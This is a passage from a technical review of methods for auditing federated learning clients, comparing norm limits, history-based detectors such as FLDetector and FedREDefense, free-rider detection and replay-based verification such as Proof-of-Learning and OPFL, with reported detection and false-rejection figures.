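The test quickly weakens as the claimed number of steps grows. With η = 0.01, G = 1 and τ = 50, the margin is 0.245L. Two gradients of norm at most 1 differ by at most 2, so the test rules out nothing once L exceeds about 8.2. Xiao and colleagues note that L is not available for neural networks. The test also relies on the starting gradient, which only the client can compute, so the under-reporter could declare one ten times too large.

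### Published tests of declared work

Nobody appears to have published an audit that tests a declared number of epochs or steps directly against the update. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveys 50 papers on defences and sorts the defences by whether the server filters, reweights or modifies updates. Its scheme includes norm-bounding but has no category for checking reported work. Without a published audit, the step-count limit has no measured detection rates, and its zero false rejection rate comes from the proof alone.

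Some systems record information about training without checking it. The survey *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022) describes one that stores timestamps and dataset sizes on a blockchain, and notes that such work makes information available for verification but does not explain how to verify it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) names skipped steps as an attack, but in outsourced fine-tuning rather than federated learning. It looks for them by repeating parts of the training.

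*Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022) proposes WEF-Defense, the method most similar to a step-count audit. Each client keeps a log of its training. After every local iteration, it measures how much each weight in the model's second-to-last layer has changed, and adds one to the count of every weight that changed by more than the average. If four weights change by 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, the average is 0.2, so the second and fourth counts go up. The client sends the final counts to the server with its update. The server uses them to separate honest clients from free-riders, and gives each group a model built only from that group's updates.

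The method relies on different weights responding to different features of the data, a pattern that a free-rider without data should find hard to imitate. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) points out that a free-rider who invents only the final parameters must now forge the table as well. This makes fabrication harder but does little against false step counts. The server could compare the table with the reported number of steps, since no count in the table can exceed the number of iterations. But the client writes both, so an under-reporter that really trains can stop recording after its first step and send a genuine table for one step.

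Other defences measure size without using the reported work. DeMAC computes the norm of the last layer's gradients after the first local epoch and flags abnormally large values. It targets clients that train on poisoned samples, which tend to increase this norm. An attacker can reduce the increase by poisoning fewer samples, though the attack may then fail. *PoCQ* (2026), a defence for federated learning without a central server, summarises an update as one norm per weight matrix. Other participants compare these norms with a reference and reject the update if enough matrices look wrong. Checking matrices separately catches a large change in one small layer that the overall norm might hide, but it misses any change that preserves all the norms.

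To test more than an update's size, Sun and colleagues' own defence, FUSE, relies on 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class held by the server. The server computes the update that each class would produce, then tries to rebuild every client's update as a mixture of these. It rejects an update if the mixture has to be too large or if no mixture fits well. In tests of seven attacks with moderately uneven class proportions across clients, FUSE rejected between 0% and 9.7% of honest updates from the high-loss clients that the fairness method is meant to help. Under the most damaging attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 73.9% with FUSE, compared with 43.8% for the best alternative. FUSE assumes a single local step, so it cannot test a declared step count, and its use of information about what honest data look like leads it to reject some honest updates.

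### Norm limits on hidden updates

Secure aggregation prevents the server from measuring an update's norm, but a client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the norm is below a limit without revealing the update.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that enforces any public test that can be written as additions and multiplications. Each client splits its update into shares, none of which reveals anything alone, and sends them to the other clients with pieces of a proof that the update passes the test. The other clients check the proof together under the server's supervision, and only updates that pass enter the sum. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, a model trained on MNIST reached the same accuracy as one trained without poisoning, and each round took 2.4 seconds.

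In both EIFFeL and RoFL, an earlier system that also enforces norm limits, the work of creating and checking proofs grows in proportion to the number of model parameters. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that EIFFeL needed 161 seconds to create and check proofs for 10,000 parameters, while the client's training took 7.6 seconds.

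Zhu and colleagues make this check faster with RiseFL, which replaces the full norm with a random sample of measurements. The server picks random vectors after the client has committed to its update, and the client proves facts about the product of its update with each vector. These products are typically larger when the update's norm is larger, so a few are enough to estimate the norm. RiseFL was up to 53 times faster than RoFL for the client and up to 164 times faster than EIFFeL. An update slightly above the limit may pass, but this becomes less likely as its norm grows. Honest updates within the limit fail only with negligible probability.

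EIFFeL's proofs are complete and almost perfectly sound, but they establish only that an update passes the public test. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that malicious clients' updates remain in the sum if they are well-formed. Proving that an update's norm is below 0.5 does not make the norm evidence that the client ran 50 training steps. Su and colleagues also distinguish checking an update's properties from checking how it was produced.

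These systems normally use one limit for all clients, whereas a step-count audit sets a limit for each claim. The difference matters when the server divides updates by reported steps. A common limit of 0.5 allows 50 honest steps, but it also allows a client that claims one step to send an update of norm 0.5, which is 50 times the longest honest step. A limit of ητG would allow that client a norm of only 0.01. EIFFeL could enforce this limit by using each client's reported count as a public parameter in its test. If the count must stay private, the client could include it in the hidden data and prove that ‖Δ‖² ≤ (ηG)²τ², but the server would also need a proof that the same τ was used in the average.

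## Judging from a client's past updates whether it is training

A server that stores clients' earlier updates can check more than the size of the latest one. It can track whether a client makes progress from round to round, predict the client's next update, or work out what a free-rider's fake update would look like and search for it. These audits need no private data, but each relies on an assumption about how honest clients behave, and an honest client that breaks the assumption can fail the audit.

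The audits in this section are meant to catch the fabricator. They ignore the reported number of steps, so they cannot catch the under-reporter, whose ten steps are real. They need each client's individual update, which ordinary secure aggregation hides, and most need the same clients to participate repeatedly. Ten hospitals that train together for months meet that last condition, but phones that a server picks at random may not.

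### attestedFL's three tests of progress

Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, compare each client with its own past. Their audit, attestedFL, has three tests, and the server leaves out of the average any client that fails one of them. (Despite the name, it involves no protected hardware.)

The first test follows the distance Δ_j(t) between the shared model that client j received in round t and the model it returned, which is the norm of its update. The prediction is that an honest client's distance settles at a small value as training converges, while a fabricator's distance varies at random. The score is an average over the last c rounds of the quantity

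1 − exp(−(t/c) · (Δ_j(t+1) − Δ_j(t)))

A shrinking distance makes this negative. With t/c = 1, a fall of 0.05 contributes −0.051 and a rise of 0.05 contributes 0.049. With t/c = 2, the same fall contributes −0.105, so later rounds count for more.

The threshold is μ − 4σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all clients' distances in the round. The printed rule accepts a client whose score is at or below this threshold, but the paper's text describes excluding clients whose rate of convergence is below it. The printed rule fits the paper's expectation that honest clients score lower than attackers. The text makes sense only if a higher rate means faster convergence, but in the formula a higher rate means slower convergence.

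The threshold is a problem whether the server rejects scores above it or below it, because it is calculated from the distances, while the scores measure how fast those distances change. If the distances average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.3. A client whose distance never changes scores 0 and passes under the printed rule. Calculating μ and σ from the scores instead would not help much. At most one value in 17 can lie four standard deviations below the mean of its group, so the printed rule would reject at least 94% of clients, and the rule in the prose could never reject anyone in a group of ten. Anyone who wants to reuse the test should check the code Al Mallah and colleagues published to see which rule they ran.

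The second test compares the output layers of a client's successive models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity should rise over the rounds for an honest client and fall for one that fabricates its updates. The paper gives no numerical threshold and is again inconsistent, because its pseudo-code passes a client when the similarity approaches zero.

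For the third test, the server measures the error of each client's model on a small validation set of its own. It rejects a client only if the error keeps rising, so a client with unusual data may have a high error throughout and still pass.

In two of the three experimental settings, MNIST and CIFAR-10, every client had a copy of the same training set and drew random batches from it. Honest clients therefore behave much alike, which makes a fabricator easier to spot than in most real federations. In the third, more realistic setting, ten travellers in Montréal each held the trips recorded on their own smartphone, and the model learned to recognise the mode of transport from 321 trip segments. When one or two clients began to send malicious updates partway through training, the first, second and third tests raised accuracy over the undefended model by an average of 41%, 45% and 43%, and all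 three together by 50%. The test set had only 87 segments, so a single segment changes accuracy by more than a percentage point.

Al Mallah and colleagues measured success by the shared model's accuracy, so the false rejection rate is unknown, even for the ten travellers, whose data differed.

The experiments also included attackers who steered the MNIST model steadily towards a fixed malicious goal. The first test improved accuracy by only 1% against these attackers, because steady movement towards any goal looks like training. The second and third tests did better. The paper does not cover clients that always agree with the shared model, such as free-riders that return the model they received, because these clients do not disrupt training.

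### FLDetector's prediction of the next update

*FLDetector* (2022) replaces these general trends with a specific prediction. If the server knows a client's last update and how the shared model has changed since, it can estimate what an honest client should send next:

predicted g_i(t) = g_i(t−1) + H(t) · (w(t) − w(t−1))

Here g_i is client i's update, written as a gradient, w is the shared model, and H is the curvature, or how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The server cannot calculate H without the clients' data, so it estimates a single H for all clients with L-BFGS, a standard method that infers curvature from recent changes in the model and the gradient.

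For example, suppose a model's only parameter moved from 4 to 3 in the last round. A client sent a gradient of 2 when the parameter was 4, and the server estimates a curvature of 0.5, so it predicts that the client's next gradient will be 2 + 0.5 × (3 − 4) = 1.5. An honest client whose loss has that curvature sends exactly 1.5. A fabricator that reverses the sign sends −1.5, which is 3 away from the prediction. But an honest client whose data give a curvature of 1 sends 1, which is 0.5 away.

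To compute each client's suspicion score, the server divides the client's prediction error by the sum of all clients' errors and averages the result over ten rounds. It then uses the gap statistic to test whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, the server splits the clients in two with k-means clustering and flags the group with the higher average score. The method therefore assumes that attackers are harder to predict than honest clients. Its supporting theorem requires all clients to draw their data from the same distribution.

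Later experiments tested the method on clients whose data differ. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and *FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) used 100 clients, 28 of them malicious. Both papers' experiments included the CIFAR-10 dataset.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Source | Detection accuracy | Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients missed |
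|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Jia and colleagues | 40% | 53.8% | 85% |
| ALIE | Jia and colleagues | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Edge | Jia and colleagues | 16% | 80% | 100% |
| Scaling | Xie and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fang | Xie and colleagues | 94% | 8.3% | 0% |
| ALIE | Xie and colleagues | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Min-Max, Min-Sum and MPAF (each) | Xie and colleagues | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A detection accuracy of 0% means every verdict was wrong, so FLDetector had divided the clients correctly and then flagged the wrong group. Xie and colleagues explain that some attacks produce updates that are more consistent from round to round than honest ones, especially when clients' data differ strongly. Both papers report the result for ALIE ("a little is enough"), an attack that calculates its updates by solving an optimisation problem. In Jia and colleagues' tests, FLDetector missed every ALIE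 attacker on all five datasets.

The results for the other two attacks that Jia and colleagues tested should be read differently, because these attackers did train. In the Scaling attack, a client trains partly on images with a hidden mark and a false label, then multiplies its update by a factor. Jia and colleagues set that factor to 1, which left the update unchanged. The Edge attackers also followed the training procedure, on data that included mislabelled examples from an unusual source. Both attacks are therefore data poisoning, and failing to flag these attackers is not an error. The serious errors in those two rows are the flags on honest clients, 43 of 80 under Scaling and 64 of 80 under Edge.

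The scaling factor of 1 probably also explains why the two papers disagree about Scaling. Jia and colleagues note that methods that rely on the size of updates often fail when the factor is close to 1, and Xie and colleagues describe Scaling as an attack that enlarges updates. The dataset also matters. On MNIST, with the factor still at 1, FLDetector classified 96% of clients correctly and flagged only 3.8% of honest ones.

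A server that acts on reversed verdicts can lower accuracy more than the attack alone would. When Xie and colleagues ran the Min-Max attack on CIFAR-10, averaging with no defence reached 45.3% accuracy, while FLDetector finished at 5.6%, worse than guessing among ten classes. Detection can also come late. In their test of the Scaling attack, FLDetector made no mistakes, but each attacker's updates had entered the average in 60 rounds before the server removed it. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) also criticises detection methods for misclassifying honest clients, particularly when attackers with different aims are active at once.

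### Rebuilding an update from synthetic data

Xie and colleagues propose FedREDefense, which checks each client's update separately instead of comparing clients with each other. The server tries to reproduce the update by training on a few invented examples. The researchers predict that this can approximately reproduce an update from real training, but not one generated by a hand-made rule.

The server starts with ten examples of pure noise for each client, together with labels that it can also adjust. It trains a copy of the shared model on them for five steps and compares the resulting change r with the client's update Δ. It then alters the examples, their labels and the learning rate to bring r closer to Δ, and repeats the process. The score is the part of the update that remains unexplained:

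e = ‖r − Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

The score is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction of zero. Honest updates typically scored between 0 and 0.3 and fabricated ones between 0.7 and 1.0, so Xie and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6. The server stops its search as soon as the score falls below the threshold, and permanently excludes any client whose score stays above it. It also keeps each client's synthetic examples as the starting point for the next round's search. Because a client's real data change little, later searches are much shorter than the first.

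If the server has matched the length as well as it can, e equals the squared sine of the angle between r and Δ. The threshold is therefore generous, since a score of 0.6 allows the client's update to point about 51 degrees away from the best reconstruction.

In the tests with 28 malicious clients, FedREDefense caught every attacker and flagged no honest client, under seven attacks on each of three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack stayed between 60.6% and 61.2%, compared with 61.7% without an attack. Detection on CIFAR-10 remained perfect when 72 of the 100 clients were malicious, and also when the data was divided more unevenly. FLDetector and most robust aggregation rules perform poorly in both situations because they use other clients as a reference.

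FedREDefense is a practical way to test the weak audit question, whether any dataset could have produced the update. But its search can fail even when such a dataset exists. Ten examples and five steps may be too few to imitate a client with varied data or a long local run, so an honest client could fail the test. The 2024 experiments used small image models and, by default, a single local epoch. A server with a larger model would have to measure honest clients' scores again before relying on a threshold of 0.6.

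A successful search doesn't prove that the client trained, either. The seven attacks were all model poisoning, and none involved a free-rider that reuses other clients' work. The server might well be able to rebuild the recycled average that Lin and colleagues described, because it comes from real training by the rest of the group. FedREDefense also failed to detect data poisoning when Xie and colleagues had malicious clients relabel every sample as the next class, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 53.0%.

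The method gives clients no extra work, but the server has to solve a small training problem for every participating client in every round. It can solve these in parallel, since each depends on only one client.

### Simulating a free-rider's update

Since a recycled average looks like real training, a server might instead score each client's contribution. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* measures how evenly the change in a model's final layer spreads across the classes, and weights each client by this score instead of its reported sample count. For three clients with equal amounts of MNIST data but different numbers of digit classes, the score rose with the accuracy each client reached alone. However, random numbers also spread evenly, so a high score is not evidence of training.

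*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, by Motoki Nakamura of Fujitsu, proposes S2-WEF, which looks for fake updates directly. The paper concerns small groups of organisations. S2-WEF builds on WEF-Defense, the method based on clients' tables of weight changes. WEF-Defense adds up each client's tables over all rounds, so if a client trains honestly at first and then stops, its early tables hide the later ones and make it hard to detect.

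Nakamura tested this by letting every client train for two rounds, after which 30% of them stopped training and sent fake updates. Detection was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of free-riders caught. A perfect detector scores 1. WEF-Defense scored 0.20 on MNIST against the recycled average. Using only the current round's table raised the score from 0.31 to 0.93 against random noise added to the shared model, on evenly divided data, but made no difference against the recycled average.

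The server can simulate this fake because it sent out the last two shared models. It subtracts one from the other, finds the weights that changed by more than the average, and enters the full number of local steps for those weights and zero for the rest. This is the table that a free-rider would produce by claiming the whole change as its own training. The server then measures how closely each client's table matches it:

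similarity = cosine similarity / (distance + a tiny constant)

Suppose a layer has four weights, clients take 20 steps, and the simulated table is (0, 20, 0, 20). An honest client might submit (6, 13, 2, 15), because different batches change different weights. This submission has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the simulated table and a distance of 10.7 from it, so its score, the similarity divided by the distance, is 0.09. A free-rider's submission of (1, 19, 0, 20) has a cosine similarity of 0.999, a distance of 1.4 and a score of 0.71. Cosine similarity barely separates the two, but dividing by the distance makes the free-rider's score about eight times as high. In one test on the Adult income dataset, this division raised the share of free-riders caught from 24% to 99.6%.

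A second score measures how far each client's table deviates from the others, which helps to find free-riders that send noise. The server uses both scores to sort the clients into two groups. If the groups are not clearly separate, it flags nobody. Otherwise it examines the group farther from the median client and flags all its members if at least half of them exceed the threshold for either score. The similarity threshold is the median plus five times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect. The deviation threshold is slightly below the highest deviation in the round (0.05 below it with ten clients). At least one client therefore always exceeds it, even when everyone is honest, so the grouping step has to prevent most false flags.

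S2-WEF judges each round separately, so it can flag a client that trained honestly in earlier rounds. In the main experiments, one of ten clients stopped training after the second round. The average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data division and type of fake. The exception, at 0.86, was Adult with unevenly divided data, where in one of five runs an honest client's table happened to resemble the simulated fake. Detection worked equally well when a different, randomly chosen client sent the fake in each round. On CIFAR-10, the method flagged about one honest client for every 27 free-riders it caught.

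By comparison, the more elaborate detector of Lin and colleagues, which first has to learn what honest updates look like, scored only 0.22 to 0.59 on evenly divided MNIST. Nakamura suggests that it did badly because the clients' data changed between the detector's training and the test, which could easily happen in a long collaboration.

S2-WEF made more mistakes when there were no free-riders, flagging 8.8% of honest clients on Adult and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. In a group of ten, that is nearly one honest organisation per round. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 90.1%, but an organisation whose reward depended on passing the audit would have reason to object.

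The method assumes that free-riders are a minority and that all clients use the same model design. The work it requires grows with the square of the number of clients, which is acceptable for 50 organisations but not for thousands of phones. Clients still supply the tables, and Nakamura lists forged tables as an open problem.

S2-WEF also assumes that every client takes the same number of local steps. A slow client that stops after 10 of 20 steps will have roughly half the usual counts in its table. The deviation score includes the table's average count, so this client may look suspicious even though all its training is real. The server could scale each table by the number of steps the client reports, but then the verdict would depend on a number the client can falsify.

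## Replaying the claimed steps

The audits described so far check an update for signs of training, such as a plausible size or a predictable change from the last round. In a replay, the auditor repeats the computation the client claims to have done and compares the result with what the client sent. This requires no assumption about what honest updates look like, so a client with unusual data passes as easily as any other. But the auditor needs the client's data, or a way to compute on data it cannot see, and replaying a step takes at least as much computation as the original, and sometimes far more.

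### What the auditor needs

To repeat one local step, the auditor needs the model from before the step, the samples in the batch and the training settings. To repeat several, it also needs the order of the batches, which can change the result. Suppose a model's only parameter starts at 0 and each step moves it a tenth of the way towards the best value for the current batch. If that value is 1 for the first batch and 0 for the second, the parameter moves to 0.1 and then to 0.09. If the batches come in the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then moves to 0.1.

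Many training procedures also use random numbers, for example to crop images or switch off parts of the network. The auditor therefore needs the seed that the client's software used to generate those numbers.

Optimisers also carry information from one step to the next. With momentum 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient of 1 moves a parameter by 0.01 if the running vector starts at zero, but by 0.055 if it is already 5. A replay that left out the running vector would reject an honest client. For this reason, the checkpoints in *ReplayAudit* contain the model together with the two running averages that Adam keeps, the step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the dataset.

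The client has to commit to its data and results before it knows what the auditor will check. The usual commitment is a hash, a short string computed from the data, for which nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same string. Without a commitment, a client that knew the auditor would replay step 7 could compute only step 7 honestly. It could also invent an update first and then search for samples that produce it. Clients often mix a secret random value into the hash, because otherwise an auditor could guess the data and check the guess against the hash.

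### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed replay in *Proof-of-Learning* mainly to let someone prove that they trained a model, for instance in a dispute over a stolen copy. They also proposed it for distributed training, in which a model's owner already has the data and hands out batches to workers it doesn't trust.

The trainer saves the model every k steps, together with the settings, a list of the samples in each batch and a signature of those samples. In each epoch, the verifier picks the Q largest changes between consecutive saved models. Honest changes tend to be small, and Jia and colleagues expected a forger's errors to be easiest to see in large ones. For each change, the verifier loads the saved model W_t, repeats the k steps and accepts the result if

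d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

Here W′ is the replayed model, W is the saved one, d measures the distance between them and δ is the tolerance. The tolerance has to be above zero because hardware and software introduce small numerical differences even when both sides compute honestly.

These differences build up over a long replay. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. They measured replay error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The error was 0.001 when they replayed one step at a time, but 0.955 when they replayed all 78,000 steps from the start, so the full replay ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Software settings that restrict randomness in the arithmetic reduced this to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage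 point. Saving the model about once per epoch kept the error well below that of a full replay without these drawbacks.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia et al., 2022) later showed that forged records can pass this kind of check.

For federated learning, there is also the problem of privacy. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On Knowledge Editing in Federated Learning*, suggested that a server could use Proof-of-Learning to check its clients, but noted that this might leak their private data and that nobody had yet solved the problem. Even light checking reveals a lot over time. Jia and colleagues calculate the share of a dataset that a verifier can expect to see as

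1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

where S is the number of steps per epoch and E the number of epochs. Suppose a client takes 20 steps per epoch and reveals the batch for one of them each time. It gives away 5% of its data in the first epoch and 99.4% over 100 epochs.

### Choosing which steps to replay

*ReplayAudit*, from November 2026, tests replay in a setting where a customer pays a provider to fine-tune a language model on the customer's data and wants to know whether the provider did the agreed work. The auditor can open the data, the model and all intermediate states, which a federated client could not allow. Training uses LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights, so the intermediate states are small enough to save often.

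After each step, the provider records the loss, the learning rate, the size of the parameter change, and hashes of the batch and of the state before and after the step. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so the provider cannot later alter or remove a record without breaking the chain. The provider also saves the complete state at regular intervals, every five steps in the main tests. The auditor draws the steps to check only after training ends and the provider has sealed the chain. For each step, the auditor restores the last state saved before it, replays training up to that step and compares the results with the records.

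This comparison requires every bit to match. Replay reproduced all 2,100 tested steps exactly, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The exact match required the same type of accelerator and the same software on both sides. Recording and deterministic arithmetic lengthened training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on input length.

In one test, the researchers planted three faults in a run of 100 steps: a false loss at step 19, a false size of change at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor randomly drew ten steps, including 35 and 51 but not 19. The auditor checked them in order and stopped at step 35, where the provider had reported a change of zero but the replay gave 0.085. If the false loss at step 19 had been the only fault, the auditor would have missed it with this draw.

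The auditor ranks steps by how unusual their reported values are. It draws about 80% of its checks from the top 15% of steps, or checks that whole group if it is too small to supply that many, and draws the rest from the remaining steps. To test whether this saves work, the researchers tampered with training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and calculated how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of picking a tampered step. They then timed complete audits with that many checks on an honest run.

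| Tampering in 100 steps | Tampered steps in the top 15% | Checks needed, uniform draw | Checks needed, ranked draw | Median audit time, uniform | Median audit time, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled in 5 steps | 2 | 37 | 12 | 265.1 s | 134.8 s |
| Learning rate quadrupled in 10 steps | 5 | 20 | 6 | 189.3 s | 62.5 s |
| Update skipped in 5 steps | 0 | 37 | 46 | 265.1 s | 364.8 s |

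Ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% for the altered learning rates but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. In the skipped-update case, the auditor spent 15 of its 46 checks on the top-ranked 15%, which contained no tampered steps. In the first row, the number of checks fell by two-thirds but audit time fell by only half, because a single check can require replaying several steps.

A real auditor could not set the number of checks this way, because it would not know which steps had been tampered with. The provider also supplies the values used to rank the steps. When the researchers replaced the values at tampered steps with ordinary-looking ones, none of those steps ranked in the top 15%. Federated clients could disguise their reports in the same way, so the server's safer choice against deliberate cheating is to draw steps uniformly at random.

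### Replay on hidden data

OPFL, which Su and colleagues published in September 2026, adapts replay to federated learning. A committee of verifiers repeats the client's computation using secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute on data that none of them holds in full. For example, a client can split the number 7 into the shares 52, −31 and −14 and give one to each of three parties. No single share reveals the 7, but the parties can add two hidden numbers by adding their shares. Multiplying hidden numbers takes more work and requires the parties to exchange messages, so training a neural network this way is slow.

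Before training starts, each client pays a deposit and commits to the batches it will use. It hashes each batch with a random value and combines the hashes into a Merkle tree, which condenses them into a single hash. The client can later prove that it committed to a particular batch without revealing the others. The training settings and the audit's limits are public before the first round.

In each round, each client computes its gradient on its own hardware and publishes a hash of it. It then sends the gradient to the committee in shares, and the committee checks every gradient against its hash. Once the hashes are public, the protocol draws the clients to audit. Each audited client also shares its batch with the committee, which confirms that the batch belongs to the committed dataset, recomputes the gradient from it and compares the result with the gradient the client sent.

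The committee sends the shares of an accepted gradient to secure aggregation. Because these are the same shares it checked, a client cannot pass the audit with one gradient and contribute another. If a gradient fails, the committee keeps it out of the average and the client loses its deposit. The committee reveals only whether the client passed, so OPFL can check individual updates without showing them to the server. A client that is not drawn for an audit only has to pass the hash check.

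The committee therefore needs to be trustworthy. Su and colleagues assume that its members follow the protocol and that any who collude are too few to reconstruct the data. They leave the choice of members to other work.

### Limits on the numerical difference

The committee's arithmetic differs from that of a graphics processor (GPU), so an honest client's gradient does not match the replay exactly. OPFL measures the difference for each parameter in two ways. If the client's gradient has the value G_j for parameter j and the replay gives G′_j, then

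absolute difference: a_j = |G_j − G′_j|

relative difference: r_j = a_j / (max(|G_j|, |G′_j|) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The relative difference matters because an error of 0.001 is negligible in a gradient of 1 but is half of a gradient of 0.002.

The committee sorts each set of differences and takes 21 quantiles, from 2% to 98%. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that nine-tenths of the differences do not exceed. Each quantile has its own limit, which makes 42 limits for the two sets, and one more limit applies to the largest absolute difference. Without that last limit, a client could change almost 2% of the parameters as much as it liked, because the 98% quantile does not depend on how large the differences above it are. That would be about 8,600 parameters in the version of LeNet used for the attack tests, an image network with 431,000 parameters.

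The verifiers set the limits before training by running honest steps both on a GPU and in multi-party computation. For each quantile, they take the highest value from these steps and multiply it by a safety factor (between 3 and 6 in the experiments). If the highest median difference were 0.0012 and the factor 3, the limit on the median would be 0.0036. A client passes only if it stays within all 43 limits.

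Su and colleagues tested how many calibration steps this takes with BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters. They calibrated on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with inputs of 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and then measured false rejection rates in four settings.

| Calibration steps | Same dataset and length | Inputs of 64 tokens | Different dataset (CoLA) | Different GPU (RTX A4500) |
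|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.33% | 32.40% | 0.10% | 2.00% |
| 50 | 0% | 4.10% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 20 calibration steps, the audit rejected almost a third of honest gradients when the inputs were twice as long. A server calibrated this way would take deposits from honest clients because their sentences were longer. Calibrating with 200 to 500 steps brought no improvement over 100, which also gave no false rejections for LeNet or for Qwen3, a language model with 600 million parameters. Changing the dataset or GPU mattered much less than changing the input length, so calibration should probably include the longest inputs clients are likely to have.

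### Attacks on OPFL

Su and colleagues tested attacks on the same three models, training all of LeNet with momentum and using LoRA on the last two layers of BERT-Base and Qwen3. They ran 2,000 steps per model and attacked a random 20% of those steps. The attackers reused an old gradient, negated the current one, multiplied it by 5 or 10, or computed it with labels other than those in the replay. No attack succeeded and the audit rejected no honest gradients, but 1,600 honest steps per model are too few to rule out a small error rate.

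An attack counted as successful only if the gradient passed the audit and had its intended harmful effect. A 0% success rate therefore does not prove that the audit rejected every false gradient, because some may have passed without having that effect. The researchers audited every step in these experiments, so the results do not include the chance that a false step is not selected for audit.

A harder test used an attacker that knows the limits and tries to stay within them. It starts with the honest gradient and adds a change between 0.01 and 10 times the gradient's length. It then adjusts the change repeatedly, looking for one that passes the audit and turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Su and colleagues ran the attack on 200 cases per model. They also ran versions tailored to the norm limits of RoFL, EIFFeL and RiseFL, using those systems' acceptance rules but not their cryptography.

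| Rule | Highest attack success, LeNet | Highest attack success, BERT-Base | Highest attack success, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| RoFL, limit on the norm | 90.5% | 33.5% | 7% |
| RoFL, limit on the largest entry | 99.5% | 37.5% | 32% |
| EIFFeL, limit on distance from a reference gradient | 89.5% | 32% | 7% |
| RiseFL, estimated norm | 98% | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| OPFL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

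The norm limits failed because they allow gradients in any direction. RoFL's limit was the length of the longest gradient in the first 100 honest steps, so a shorter gradient could be changed substantially and harmfully and still pass. On LeNet, a change twice as long as the honest gradient succeeded in 90% of cases, with or without this limit. The limit helped against larger changes, reducing the success rate from 100% to 37% when the change was ten times as long as the honest gradient.

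Su and colleagues also concentrated the attack on a few of LeNet's parameters to test the weak point of the quantile limits. When the attacker could change 10% of the parameters, the researchers removed the quantile limits above 90%, so the check relied mainly on the limit on the largest difference. The attack succeeded in up to 56.5% of cases without a check and in none with OPFL. When the attacker could change 1% of the parameters and all the quantile limits were in place, the figures were 43% and 0%.

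These results are strong for large changes, but they do not show how much harm an attacker could do with small ones. When the change was 1% as long as the gradient, the attack never succeeded even without a check, so OPFL's 0% at that size is not evidence of protection. *ReplayAudit* objects to any tolerance because an attacker could make small changes that each pass but add up over many steps. Su and colleagues measured the effect of one gradient at a time, so their tests do not answer this objection. OPFL could not use *ReplayAudit*'s exact comparison, because OPFL's two computations never match exactly.

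### Several local steps per round

OPFL tests only one local step per round, but clients in federated averaging usually take many. Su and colleagues suggest extending their method by treating each local step as a separate computation and committing to the models in between.

A client that takes 20 steps would have to commit to its 20 batches in order, the 19 intermediate models and the state of its optimiser at each point. The server knows the starting model and can work out the final one from the update. The committee could then replay any step from the model before it and compare the result with the model after it. If all 20 steps match within the tolerance, the client did the training it claims on the data it committed to, so a fabricated update must contain at least one step that does not match.

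A fabricated report may contain only one false step. The fabricator among the four test clients could train honestly for 19 steps and then jump to an arbitrary model in the 20th. Replaying one randomly chosen step would have a 5% chance of catching this, and replaying five would have a 25% chance. To be certain, the committee would have to replay all 20.

Replay is better at catching the under-reporter, which runs ten steps but claims one and can get past the norm limit. To claim one step, the client must commit to a single step from the server's model to its final model, and one step on the committed batch would not normally produce the result of ten. Any audit would therefore catch the client unless the difference fell within the tolerance. The slow client commits to its ten real steps and passes. The client that trained faithfully on mislabelled data also passes.

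The committee could avoid intermediate models by replaying all 20 steps in a row and comparing only the final results. But numerical differences would build up, as they did in the long replays of Proof-of-Learning. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which replays sampled parts of outsourced fine-tuning inside protected hardware, also reports larger errors when more steps are replayed at a time. A wider tolerance would accept these errors but would also let larger manipulations pass, and the verifiers would have to calibrate it separately for each number of steps.

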